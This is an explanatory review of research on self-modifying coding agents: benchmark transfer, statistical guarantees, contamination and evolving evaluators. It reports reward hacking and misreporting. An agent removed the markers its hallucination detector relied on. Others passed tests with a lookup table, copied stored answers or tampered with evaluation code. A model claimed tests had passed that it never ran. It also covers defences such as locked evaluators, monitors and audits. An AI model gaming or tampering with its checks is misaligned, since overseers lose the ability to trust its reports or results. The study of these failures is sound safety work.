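### Why do the studies disagree?

Self-modification doubled the score of DGM's original agent on a new benchmark, but the same method with DeepSeek produced no gain on two new benchmarks. Both runs started from similar agents, with a command-line tool and an editor that could only replace whole files, but the models were very different. DGM's original agent solved 20% of SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the DeepSeek agent started at 64% on its subset of SWE-bench. A stronger model can work around a clumsy tool, so repairing the tool helps it less.

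The earlier Polyglot results fit this explanation. The gain was large with o3-mini, which started at 14.2%, and tiny with the two models that started above 30%. But a high starting score can't be the whole reason, because ELITE began with the same model and scaffold as the other two systems and improved on both transfer benchmarks.

The size of the selection set may also matter. HGM's successful transfer followed a search with 8,000 evaluations on 500 tasks, and its failed transfer followed a search with 800 evaluations on 60 tasks. A hint that suits one kind of project can noticeably raise the score on 60 tasks but would have less effect on a larger and more varied set. The new tasks were also more similar to the old ones in the successful transfer. Verified and Lite both consist of bug reports from Python projects, while the Pro subset comes from eleven projects in several languages.

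Three consistent runs make the failure to transfer look more certain than it is. HGM's DeepSeek agents gained an average of 1.0 point over the 100 transfer tasks. When two agents differ on a fifth of 100 tasks, a single comparison between them has a standard error of 4.5 points, so a true gain of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. Repeating the search reduces the effect of luck in the runs, but it doesn't make the tasks more representative, and all 50 Verified tasks come from Django and Sphinx. Every change on Verified is also measured from the same starting score of 32 solved tasks out of 50. If the starting agent solved two of those by luck, every reported change on that benchmark would be 4 points too low.

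The results are therefore compatible with a small gain for DGM and HGM on the transfer benchmarks, but not one close to their gain on Pro. Separating the effects of the model, the starting agent and the selection tasks would take a larger experiment that changes only one of them at a time. *EvoAgentBench* (2026) found that transfer depends on the combination of field, scaffold and model, so a result from one combination may not hold for another.

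### How ELITE improves an agent without testing it on tasks

ELITE decides which changes to keep by reading code. Each generation has five steps:

1. A language model reads the current agent's code and a short history of earlier changes, then proposes seven improvements. Each proposal names a specific weakness and one way to fix it.
2. The agent implements each proposal separately, always starting from the same parent. This produces seven children with one main change each.
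3. A program discards children that don't compile or load, or that change files they shouldn't.
4. The agent reviews the remaining changes, picks one to three children that fit together well, and reads their code in full. It then writes a new version of the parent that combines their useful parts.
5. The program checks the new version more strictly, including whether its tools and main loop run correctly. If the version passes, it becomes the next parent. Otherwise the old parent stays.

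In one generation, the parent's command-line tool couldn't handle very long output and didn't report whether a command had failed. One child reported failures but still timed out on long output. Another returned all the output but no failure code. The combined version returned all 100,000 lines of a test output and the correct failure code.

Combining changes also gives the agent a chance to correct them. One child had added an approximate text search to the editing tool. When asked to replace `timeout_s`, which wasn't in the file, the tool replaced `timeout_ms` instead. The combined version kept the search but allowed only differences in trailing spaces. The agent can find faults like this by reading the code, without running a benchmark.

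With DeepSeek, a run of ten generations took 4.9 hours and cost about $8, compared with 15.7 hours and $30 for HGM and 43.2 hours and $45 for DGM. The times aren't directly comparable because the systems ran different numbers of processes in parallel, but the saving comes largely from not running any tasks.

Ren and colleagues later tested the intermediate agents of one DeepSeek run. The first accepted version raised the Pro score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and all later generations together added only 5 points. Six of the seven children in that first step scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on their own, while the seventh solved almost nothing. It's surprising that six separate changes each added at least 16 points. Several of them may have fixed the same problem in different ways, or the starting agent may have scored low by chance. Either would help explain why large gains on Pro were easy to get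 but hard to repeat elsewhere.

ELITE also improved a better starting agent. Ren and colleagues applied it to mini-swe-agent, an established open-source coding agent, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. The agent's score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on Pro, from 70% to 78% on Verified and from 72% to 78% on Polyglot.

All this evidence still comes from benchmarks. ELITE's checks establish that an agent runs, which is a much weaker requirement than a net gain. In the DeepSeek run, two of the accepted versions scored lower than their parents, and the system had no way to detect this. Anyone using ELITE on a new kind of work would have to test whether the final agent was better than the first. The advantage is that a benchmark not used in the search can serve as a fair final test.

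### Does selection by score reduce transfer?

It is tempting to conclude that DGM and HGM transferred badly because they selected agents by score. Ren and colleagues tested variants of ELITE that bear on this. In three of them, the system still made seven children but kept one of them whole instead of combining their changes. It picked that child by its score on 30 Pro tasks, by a language model's judgement, or by paired comparisons of code as in SIFT. All the results are for DeepSeek:

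| Version | Pro | Verified | Polyglot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 62.7% |
| Full ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 76.1% |
| One child, chosen by task score | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% | 74.6% |
| One child, chosen by a model | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% | 71.8% |
| One child, chosen by paired comparisons | 85.0% | 72.0% | 46.0% | 67.7% |
| Only one proposal per generation | 81.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 69.9% |
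| Seven proposals implemented together | 78.3% | 72.0% | 66.0% | 72.1% |
| No validity checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% | 52.0% |

Choosing the child by task score gave the best result on Pro, 6 points above full ELITE, but lower scores than full ELITE on the two transfer benchmarks, Verified and Polyglot. The fairer comparison is with the version in which a model chose the child, because both keep one child whole. Choosing by score beat that version by 8 points on Pro without reducing transfer, since both averaged 66% on Verified and Polyglot together. Full ELITE's advantage on the transfer benchmarks seems to come from combining changes.

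Each variant was run only once, and a gap of 4 points on 50 tasks is only two tasks. The version with paired comparisons scored 72% on Verified and 46% on Polyglot, which shows how erratic single runs can be. If the pattern holds up, a system could use both approaches, combining compatible changes and then using task scores to reject combinations that make the agent worse.

The validity checks have a much clearer effect. Without them, the average over three runs fell to 52.0%, more than 10 points below the starting agent. Many of ELITE's proposals are good, but one broken tool can undo the gains from all the others. Benchmark scores also protect against broken tools, since an agent that can't run solves no tasks.

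### What learning theory guarantees

In statistical learning theory, whether success on known examples implies success on new ones depends on how many different patterns the learner could have fitted. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can separate any ten points into two groups, even if the groups are random, so a perfect fit to ten points is no evidence that it will classify an eleventh correctly. Likewise, an agent with unlimited room for notes could store an answer to every selection task.

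The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension of a family of predictors, which is the largest number of examples for which the family can match every possible set of yes-or-no labels. If there is no largest number, the VC dimension is infinite.

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, first published in October 2025, uses this measure to state the capacity limit mentioned earlier precisely. Learners that change themselves keep a general learning guarantee if and only if the family of all predictors they could end up using has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately isn't enough. For example, a version that contains one fixed table of answers has a VC dimension of 0, but if the agent can rewrite the table in any way, the family of all possible tables has an infinite VC dimension.

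The paper turns this into an acceptance rule. It is also called Two-Gate, although it differs from Cai and colleagues' rule of that name. The first gate requires the new version to come from a family, fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K. The second requires the error rate on n validation examples to fall by at least

2ε + τ.

Here τ is the smallest true improvement the designers want, and ε is large enough that, with high probability, every predictor in the family has a measured error within ε of its true error. The old version's measured error may be too high by ε and the new version's too low by ε, but subtracting 2ε from the measured improvement still leaves a true improvement of at least τ.

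Because ε covers every member of the family at once, the system may reuse the same validation examples for any number of changes. The system can also accept only a limited number of changes. If the first version has an error rate of 40%, the best in the family has 10%, and τ is 2 points, it can accept at most 15.

This guarantee has a high price. Apart from a constant factor, ε equals

√((K + ln(1/δ)) / n),

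where δ is the allowed chance of failure. With K = 20, δ = 5% and the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ε is about 21 points, so a change would have to reduce measured errors by more than 40 points. With 50,000 tasks, the requirement would be a little over 4 points. A family of programs that an agent could write would probably have a far larger K, and nobody knows how to calculate it for a coding agent.

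The theorem is about the worst case, so an infinite VC dimension means that there is no guarantee for every possible distribution of tasks, but an agent may still do well on new ones. The paper acknowledges that modern neural networks generalise far better than such bounds predict, and coding agents may too. For example, a new tool that handles long output is useful for reasons unrelated to the particular tasks that revealed the problem.

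The guarantee also covers only new examples from the same distribution as the old ones. It is therefore relevant to the gap between DGM's 50 selection tasks and the rest of Polyglot, but not to whether an agent selected on SWE-bench Pro will do well on Polyglot. Predicting that requires some assumption about what the two benchmarks have in common, however much data there is from one of them.

### Tasks that the model has seen before

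A held-out task may still have been in the model's training data. SWE-bench uses public bug reports whose fixes are also public, so a model may have been trained on the answers. Zhang and colleagues consider this likely for SWE-bench and less likely for Polyglot. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, according to *SWE-bench Verified* by the research group Epoch AI (2026). Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

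*EvoAgentBench* argues that such contamination changes absolute scores but not the comparison between agents that use the same model. This is a good reason to trust the direction of a difference more than the scores, but contamination can still change the size of the difference. Suppose the model has memorized the answers to 40% of the tasks, and a better scaffold raises its success rate on the rest from 30% to 40%. The total score then rises from 58% to 64%, so a 10-point improvement on unfamiliar tasks looks like 6 points. This could make transfer to SWE-bench Verified look weaker than it is.

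Contamination could also create a gain. A prompt that makes the model list the project's name and version before it starts might help it recall the published fix, but would be useless on a private project. Faulty tests can have a similar effect. If a test requires a particular error message that the instructions don't mention, an agent can pass only by guessing or remembering the message, and selection will favour changes that make either more likely.

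To reduce the risk of contamination, Wang and colleagues also tested HGM's agent on SWE-bench-Live, which uses more recent bug reports. With GPT-5.1 Codex mini, it solved 27.0% of the tasks in the benchmark's Lite version, compared with the previous best result of 24.7%. This suggests that the agent doesn't depend on remembered answers. But Wang and colleagues don't report running the starting agent on the same tasks with the same model, so this result doesn't show how much of the score came from the self-modifications.

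## What happens when the agent raises the score without doing the task?

An agent that recalls a published fix still produces working code, but other changes raise the score without the agent doing any more of the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that found the expected answers in stored results from earlier tests and copied them. They scored 100% on 47 contract-analysis cases, compared with 68.1% in an environment without those files.

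The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, in work on British monetary policy. Most people now quote Goodhart's law in a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A benchmark score is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Zhang and colleagues call it objective hacking when an agent raises such a score without fulfilling its purpose. Many other papers call this reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning.

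The effect of a change on the expected score can be split into two parts:

change in score = change in real performance + change in everything else that affects the score.

An agent's score can rise because it does the task better or because it gains points without doing the task, through copied answers, faulty tests or altered records. If a fix that improves the agent's work adds 3 points and an exploit adds 30, a system that selects changes by score will choose the exploit.

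### Selection doesn't require an intent to cheat

The modifier can introduce an exploit by chance. Suppose 1% of its proposals contain one. The chance that at least one of 150 proposals does is then 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 78%. If the exploit raises the score more than any legitimate change, a system that returns its highest-scoring agent will return one that contains it. Versions built from that agent's code inherit the exploit, and because removing it would lower the score, selection tends to reject changes that do so.

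*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that raised the score without doing the task. Its coding agents build whole programs, such as databases and compilers, from a written specification. The agents can see tests that check one feature at a time, while held-out tests check whether the features work together. In one run, the task was to write a C compiler. An early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Another version was a 2,900-line table that matched each visible test program to its precomputed output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the search kept it because of its higher visible score.

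Such blatant exploits were rare. More often, features worked individually but failed in combination. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, although it is closer to unfinished work. In both cases, the visible score greatly overstated what the program could do.

A longer search can widen the gap. In an earlier study in the same paper, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. Many programs ran faster in isolation but didn't speed up the training of a real model. The gap between the success rates on these two tests grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Some of these failures were surely honest attempts that didn't help in a larger program, but the agents were increasingly improving speed in isolation rather than the speed of training.

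### DGM's hallucination experiment

Zhang and colleagues found a clear case of objective hacking when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop an agent from reporting tool calls it had never made. When its context became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one log, it reported that six software tests had passed, although it had run none.

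To detect invented calls, the researchers had the agent's code put markers around the record of every real call. If these markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. On each task, the agent could earn up to 1 point for having no invented calls. It could earn up to 1 more for using tools every time it called the model, but only if it had no invented calls. The final score, from 0 to 2, was the average over three SWE-bench tasks.

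In a run of 150 iterations, Agent 96 reached a score of 1.67 through real improvements. Its ancestors had first improved how tool calls were recorded, then tried several ways of handling invented calls, such as deleting them from the output. Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, without solving the problem. It had removed the markers that the detector relied on, despite instructions not to change them.

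The comments in agent 114's code describe the change as a switch to a more structured record. In another program this could be a sensible clean-up, so the code doesn't show whether the model meant to defeat the detector, but the effect on selection is the same whether it did or not.

### Why a stricter statistical test doesn't help

Statistical tests protect against lucky scores, but an exploit really does raise the measured score. Agent 114 would probably have scored well in every repeat of the test. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their error budget can't correct for a badly chosen objective or an altered evaluator.

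An exploit may pass a strict test more easily than a real improvement. Suppose the incumbent fails 20 of 40 tasks, and an exploit makes the evaluator mark every task as solved. The candidate then wins 20 comparisons and loses none. PACE would accept it after the eighth win. Under SGM's shared error budget, the tenth test requires 19 straight wins, and the candidate would pass that too.

The genuine improvement in the earlier example, which fixes eight tasks and breaks two on average, passes PACE only 17% of the time. If a run contains ten such improvements and one exploit, greedy acceptance keeps about 9.7 of the improvements and PACE keeps about 1.7, but both keep the exploit. The exploit therefore makes up 37% of the changes accepted under PACE, compared with 9% under greedy acceptance.

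### Exploits that stay in the lineage

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for such problems in the published logs of existing systems. They had the language model GPT-5.6 Luna examine each change for signs that it interfered with how the agent ran, how the system measured or recorded its results, or how it chose which version to keep. One example is a two-line edit that replaces a computed accuracy with 100% before saving it. Besides DGM and Hyperagents, the audit covered ADAS and AFlow, which search for better agent designs and workflows.

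| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

The final best agents had an average of 3.5 findings in DGM and 5.2 in Hyperagents. Some had entered the lineage in the first ten iterations and were still there after 80 to 100.

These are not rates of objective hacking, because the audit's criteria ignore both intent and whether the change raised the score. A change that only leaves something out of a log can count. In a test with planted edits, the auditor also missed 25.1% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless edits in the same places. If a change contained ten such harmless edits and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.937¹⁰, or 48%. The auditor probably flags ordinary harmless edits less often,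 since the ones in the test were designed to resemble harmful edits, but Wang, Zhang and Shao checked only a sample of its output by hand.

Zhang and colleagues monitored DGM's changes themselves and reported no harmful or malicious behaviour in its agents. The two accounts are compatible because altering a log can make a result unreliable without being malicious.

### Can an agent become more capable and less safe?

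A self-modification can also improve the agent's work while doing damage that the score doesn't measure. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) calls this misevolution and suggests three causes. Safety training may be shallow and easy to undo, agents may trust outside information and their own past experience too much, and repeated feedback may strengthen their focus on finishing the task.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan et al., 2026) studied this problem with a simulated personal assistant that had access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The assistant first did five ordinary tasks, during which it could change its instructions, memory procedures or tools. It received feedback on how well it completed them but not on safety. The researchers then switched off self-modification and gave it five new tasks, each of which it could complete safely. An unmodified copy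 of the assistant did the same tasks for comparison.

The experiment covered three language models and 720 final tests:

| Measure | Unmodified | Self-modified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed in the final tests | 35.7% | 47.2% |
| Safety failures in the final tests | 0% | 43.9% |
| Safety failures over all drafts of the tasks | 24.2% | 32.2% |

The gap in the second row is largely due to the design. An automated search rewrote each task up to five times to find versions on which the modified assistant failed and the unmodified one stayed safe. The results show that self-modification can lead to such failures, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

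The third row is more informative because it also counts the drafts that the search rejected. The modified assistant failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts and the unmodified one in 833, a difference of 8 percentage points that is far too large to be chance. But the same search had shaped these drafts, so the difference may still be exaggerated. In addition, a language model judged all the results. The comparison also measures the effect of self-modification as a whole, not of any particular change.

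Tools led to failures most often, in 55.8% of the final tests, compared with 38.8% for changed instructions and 37.1% for changed memory procedures. In one case, the assistant wrote a tool that removed private details only on request. This may have suited the original task, but it exposed the details whenever a later task used the tool without asking for their removal.

The AIDE² run by Srikanth and colleagues is evidence that an agent's scores can rise without an increase in reward hacking. They measured reward hacking on 38 combinations of a GPU program and a training setup, none of which had guided the search. A case counted as hacking if the program ran faster in isolation but didn't speed up training. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% for the version from step 47 and 32% for the final one. The agent the company's engineers had developed also had a rate of 39%.

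The selection method may have helped reduce the hacking, because it used results on data that the agents couldn't see while they worked. The final agent also reminded its model about this hidden data in every prompt that asked for code. But Srikanth and colleagues don't know which changes reduced the hacking. The drop of 23 points would have a standard error of about 11 points if the 38 results were independent, and all the agents came from a single run.

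### Hiding and protecting the evaluator

Zhang and colleagues didn't let the modifier see the functions that checked for invented tool calls, and it still produced agent 114. They report that objective hacking was more frequent when the functions were visible, but give no rate, so it's unclear how much hiding them helped. Hiding the code stops the modifier from writing changes to fit it, but selection can still favor a change that exploits the functions by accident, because that change raises the score.

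Telling the agent not to cheat seems to be a weak safeguard. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. An explicit rule about valid solutions lowered the reward-hacking rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

A stronger measure is to put the evaluator where the agent can't edit it. Wu and colleagues make this a condition of SGM's guarantee. Their protected verification layer contains the evaluator, the statistical test and the record of the error budget, and it controls access to the test data. The agent may change anything outside this layer, but a change to the layer itself needs a separate justification.

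Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured what such protection achieves. In their experiments, agents edited the code for three machine-learning tasks, and the evaluation code was in the same folder. Scripted attacks tried both to alter the evaluation and to read the test data during training:

| Protection | Altering the evaluation succeeded | Reading test data succeeded |
|---|---|---|
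| None | 100% | 100% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Agents told only to improve the score tampered with the evaluator in half of the episodes and never tried to read the test data. Locking the evaluator made the tampering useless but increased running time by 25% to 31%. These unscripted results are weak evidence about current agents, since the two models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen, are much weaker than today's best. The tampering rate was 50% for both models, and each of two agent designs supplied half the episodes, so one design may account for all the tampering.

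A locked evaluator can still receive false evidence. Agent 114 didn't need to change the detection functions, because they checked for markers that its own code produced. A safer design would record tool calls in the environment that runs the tools, outside the agent's code, and compare that record with the agent's report. *BenchShield* (2026) describes two other runs that got full marks from isolated evaluators. In one, the submitted work disabled a check that the evaluator relied on, and in the other, the agent found the answers online.

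Sometimes the evaluator is broken and the agent repairs it. In the AIDE² run, one task's scoring script crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the final agent included a small patch that prevented this. The repair was useful, and Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system fixed the fault instead of exploiting it. But the patch presumably also raised the agent's score on that task without making it better at research. An agent that can repair a scoring script can also weaken one, so a person should approve any such patch and then retest older versions of the agent with the corrected script.

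### What held-out tests can miss

A held-out test would expose the fake C compiler, since its table contains no answers for new programs. But new tests of the same kind may miss the same exploits as the old ones. Agent 114, for example, would pass the hallucination check on any number of new tasks. Catching its exploit requires either a different way of detecting invented calls or a person who reads the logs.

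Zhao and colleagues give another example, a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. It passed all 900-plus programs in a test suite that developers use to check real compilers. On the held-out tests in *SpecBench*, it scored 83.3%, mostly because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject. The original suite contained only valid programs, so adding more tests of that kind would never have exposed the fault.

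Designers could add the missing kind of test to the visible tests that agents work on. Zhao and colleagues tried this with tests that combine features. The gap between visible and held-out scores fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. Once agents work on a test, it is no longer an independent check, so a later audit needs new tests.

### Reviewing changes and tracing them back

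The researchers caught agent 114 by examining what it had done. People can recognise that a change defeats the purpose of a test even if nobody wrote a rule against it. But reading code takes time, and exploits can look like routine clean-ups. Srikanth and colleagues also found their evolved agents complex and hard to interpret, with parts that may no longer do anything.

A traceable archive reduces reviewers' work because they can start with the changes that led to the final agent. In the AIDE² run, that means reading seven accepted rewrites instead of all 99. The DGM archive records every agent's parent and code changes, so a reviewer who finds an exploit can see where it first appeared and which agents inherited it. ADAS's published logs don't contain enough information to trace exploits this way.

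An archive doesn't detect faults by itself, though, and undoing a change late can also discard later improvements. Agent 114 was two changes away from the starting agent, so going back would lose little. If a fault entered before iteration 10 of an 80-iteration run, returning to the last clean version could lose most of the progress. The alternative is to remove the fault from the final agent and retest the agent, since later changes may depend on the fault.

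Language models can review far more changes than people can. In the audit study, GPT-5.6 Sol found 86.7% of the planted harmful edits and flagged 9.3% of the harmless ones. But if a run contains ten exploits and the reviewer has an independent 86.7% chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.867¹⁰, or 76%. If the reviewer's verdict also decides which changes survive, selection would favour exploits that the reviewer tends to miss.

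Having an agent review its own work is even less reliable. In the earlier study included in *SpecBench*, some agents checked their changes for signs of reward hacking whenever their score improved. The rate of hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on GPU programs but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

Das and colleagues tried monitoring the model's written reasoning instead. Their monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from changed instructions or memory procedures, but only 55% of those that came from changed tools. The reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in a tool the agent uses.

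### Making safety part of the score

Zhang and colleagues, like SICA's designers, suggest including safety in the evaluation criteria. A minimum safety score keeps the system from trading safety for speed, but it doesn't prevent objective hacking, because the safety score is also a proxy.

The hallucination experiment was meant to improve honesty by selecting agents that scored well on a measure of it, but the agent with the perfect score had disabled the measure. A change that breaks no rules and has no useful content can also raise a score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, one such change raised the pass rate on a reasoning test from 23.1% to 80.0%.

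Designers can reduce this risk by keeping some safety tests out of the selection process and running them only on the final agent. These tests should use different evidence from the tests that guided the search. For invented tool calls, a test could compare the agent's report with the environment's record of which tools ran.

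## Should the evaluator change as the agent improves?

A benchmark can also stop being useful because the agent solves nearly all of it. If the incumbent fails only 3 of 60 tasks, a candidate can win at most three comparisons. PACE requires at least eight wins, so it would reject even a candidate that solves all 60 tasks.

A program can check whether code passes its tests, but there is no automatic test for whether a research paper is worth publishing. For work like this, the evaluator is usually a judge, a language model with grading instructions, and an agent may get better at exploiting the judge's mistakes.

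Both problems are reasons to improve the evaluator during the run, but then scores from different times may not be comparable. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) points out that a new judge can change a score even when the responses stay the same. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026), corrections to the evaluation lowered the score of the same 20 reports from 0.92 to 0.79. If an evaluator instead became more lenient, an unchanged agent would seem to have improved.

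A newer judge isn't always better. Yang and colleagues compared judges from two model families on four datasets. They found only one robust gain between neighbouring versions, from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to one with 4 billion.

An automatic check can approve a broken judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a system that rewrote a judge's prompt to bring its scores closer to human ones. One rewrite replaced the grading rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program couldn't read the judge's output, so it silently recorded a 3 for everything. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human scores than the original judge's 4s and 5s, with an average error of 0.92 instead of 0.96, so the system adopted the broken prompt. Only a human audit caught the mistake.

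### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system (RQGM) that lets the evaluator change only at certain times. "Red Queen" refers to biologist Leigh Van Valen's hypothesis that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do too.

RQGM combines the search method of the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) with the self-editing programs of Hyperagents. Each version in its archive contains several agents, such as a paper writer and a paper reviewer, and a meta agent that can edit the code of all of them. The search therefore produces new writers and reviewers together, and a change to their shared code can improve both.

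Each run is divided into epochs, and one frozen reviewer scores all the writers within an epoch. This gives HGM's search the repeatable trials that its theory assumes. If the reviewer changed partway through an epoch, the success rate would combine verdicts from a lenient reviewer and a strict one, so it would not measure success by either reviewer's standard.

A new reviewer can take over only at the end of an epoch. The system compares the current reviewer with its challengers on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For paper reviewers, these are papers with real conference decisions. Each reviewer's score is the accuracy it has a 95% probability of exceeding, given its results. HGM chooses its final agent in a similar way.

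This rule guards against small samples, but it doesn't test whether the difference between two reviewers is real. A challenger that got 41 of 50 papers right would replace a reviewer that got 40 right, although a one-paper difference is very weak evidence that it is more accurate. The search also produces many challengers, so the winner's curse applies to reviewers as well as writers.

### Re-scoring the incumbent

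When a new reviewer takes over, RQGM erases every score that depended on the old one. It keeps the others, such as the reviewers' results on the anchor. An invented example shows why. Writer A is the incumbent, and the old reviewer accepted 30 of its 40 papers. A stricter reviewer then takes over and accepts 22 of 40 papers by a new writer, B:

| Writer | Old reviewer | New reviewer |
|---|---|---|
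| A, from stored scores | 75% | |
| A, after re-scoring | 75% | 40% |
| B | | 55% |

The new reviewer accepted 55% of agent B's papers, while agent A's stored 75% came from the old reviewer, so comparing the two rates would make B look 20 points worse. When the new reviewer also judges A's 40 papers, it accepts only 16 (40%), so B is 15 points better. Re-scoring makes the comparison fair, but with 40 papers per agent, the difference still has a standard error of 11 points.

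If a paper costs $2 to write and 10 cents to review, re-scoring A's 40 stored papers costs $4. Having A write 40 new ones would add $80. The new papers would give a slightly fairer result, because A may have become the incumbent partly through luck with the stored ones. Re-scoring an archive of 50 writers would cost $200. If the new evaluator used different tasks, the stored outputs would be useless and every agent would have to run again.

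RQGM limits re-scoring in two ways. It re-scores an old agent only when the search returns to it, and it allows the evaluator to be replaced only after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on evaluations. The main runs had 12,288 evaluations. Even if every possible replacement happened and each one led the system to re-score all earlier results, that would add up to at most 16,383 re-scorings. Allowing a replacement after every evaluation could require about 75 million.

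In a control run that kept the old scores, replacing the evaluator barely changed the ranking of the agents. When the old scores were erased, the ranking changed substantially and didn't change back. Iacob and colleagues see this as a kind of curriculum in which agents face increasingly strict standards. But a lasting change in the ranking only shows that the new evaluator gives higher scores to different agents, and it could still measure quality less accurately than the old one.

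### Do the writers produce better papers?

In the main paper-writing experiment, the writer received the title and abstract of a real paper and had to write the rest. The baseline combined Hyperagents with HGM's search and kept its reviewer fixed. Each of the writers selected for comparison then produced 100 papers, and four AI reviewers decided whether to accept them. The same reviewers also judged 100 real conference submissions:

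| Reviewer | Real papers | Baseline writer | RQGM writer, similar cost | RQGM writer, best found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's prompt | 13% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Original Hyperagents | 25% | 12% | 43% | 40% |
| Baseline's evolved reviewer | 45% | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| RQGM's strict reviewer | 32% | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Average | 28.8% | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |

The RQGM writer had 1.78 times the baseline writer's acceptance rate with about the same token use. The best writer had 1.86 times the baseline's rate, but the search used about five times as many tokens to find it. One panel member came from RQGM itself, but without that reviewer, the ratios would still be 1.64 and 1.70.

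The baseline's fixed reviewer, however, was Sakana AI's prompt, which rejects nearly everything and so gives a writer little information about which changes help. The experiment therefore compares a changing reviewer with a fixed one that was badly suited to the job.

A lenient fixed reviewer can be just as uninformative. In a smaller experiment with the model Nemotron 3 Super, Iacob and colleagues turned off reviewer replacement. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so it could no longer distinguish that writer from a better one. A well-chosen fixed reviewer might have done better than either of these.

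### Does acceptance by AI reviewers show quality?

The panel's verdicts are weak evidence that the papers are good. The four reviewers' acceptance rates ranged from 5% to 86% on the same 100 papers by the best writer, so the average depends heavily on which reviewers are on the panel. All four also ran on GPT-5.5, the model that wrote the papers, so they may share its preferences.

More troubling, the panel accepted an average of 40.5% of the best writer's papers but only 28.8% of the real ones. The RQGM writer started as a single call to a language model without tools, and the published list of changes in its lineage doesn't include running experiments, so it had no research to report beyond what the abstract described. Several of the changes fixed formatting or made the papers longer, which could raise acceptance without improving the science.

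A panel of different models could still share a mistake. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) changed the data in scientific tasks so that the evidence pointed to a different conclusion. Almost nine times out of ten, agents that followed the new evidence scored below those that ignored it. Judges from two model families made the same error because they graded against the old answer key.

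Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that their panel measures acceptance by other reviewers, not scientific merit, and that no person graded the papers. Having experts review even a sample, without knowing which system wrote each paper, would provide much stronger evidence.

### Correcting a bias towards AI-written papers

The baseline's evolved reviewer matched 88% of the real conference decisions, more than any other reviewer in the comparison. But it accepted 86% of the papers by RQGM's best writer and only 45% of real papers, a ratio of 1.91. The ratio for the baseline's own writer was 1.42. A writer that evolved against this reviewer could get high scores without improving much.

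To correct this, RQGM collects the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer accepted and rewards later reviewers for rejecting them. In the paper's formal description, a reviewer's score is then

Q = 0.5 × A + 0.25 × R + 0.25 × P,

where A is the share of accepted conference papers that it accepts, R is the share of rejected conference papers that it rejects, and P is the share of the collected AI papers that it rejects.

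Suppose a lenient reviewer has A = 0.9, R = 0.9 and P = 0.2, while a strict one has A = 0.75, R = 0.95 and P = 0.8. The lenient reviewer scores 0.725 and the strict one scores 0.8125, even though the strict one rejects more good papers. A reviewer that rejected everything would score only 0.5.

The resulting reviewer accepted 31% of the best writer's papers and 32% of the real ones, and its accuracy on conference decisions was 80%. Its main instruction, which included a warning not to be "swayed by fluent writing alone", had appeared early in its lineage. The collected papers mattered because they made the search prefer that lineage.

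Equal acceptance rates are the right target only if the AI papers are as good as the real ones on average. If the AI papers are worse, the corrected reviewer is still too lenient. The method also counts every acceptance of a collected paper as a mistake, even if the paper is good.

When a task has a definite answer, having the judge solve it before grading may work as a simpler correction. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a small judge without reference answers accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, even when its prompt told it to check them. When it had to write its own answer before comparing, the rate fell to 1.2%. This depends on the judge being able to solve the problem, which it did 97% of the time. A judge can't do the same for a research paper, because there is no single correct version to write down.

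### Grading proofs and reviewing code

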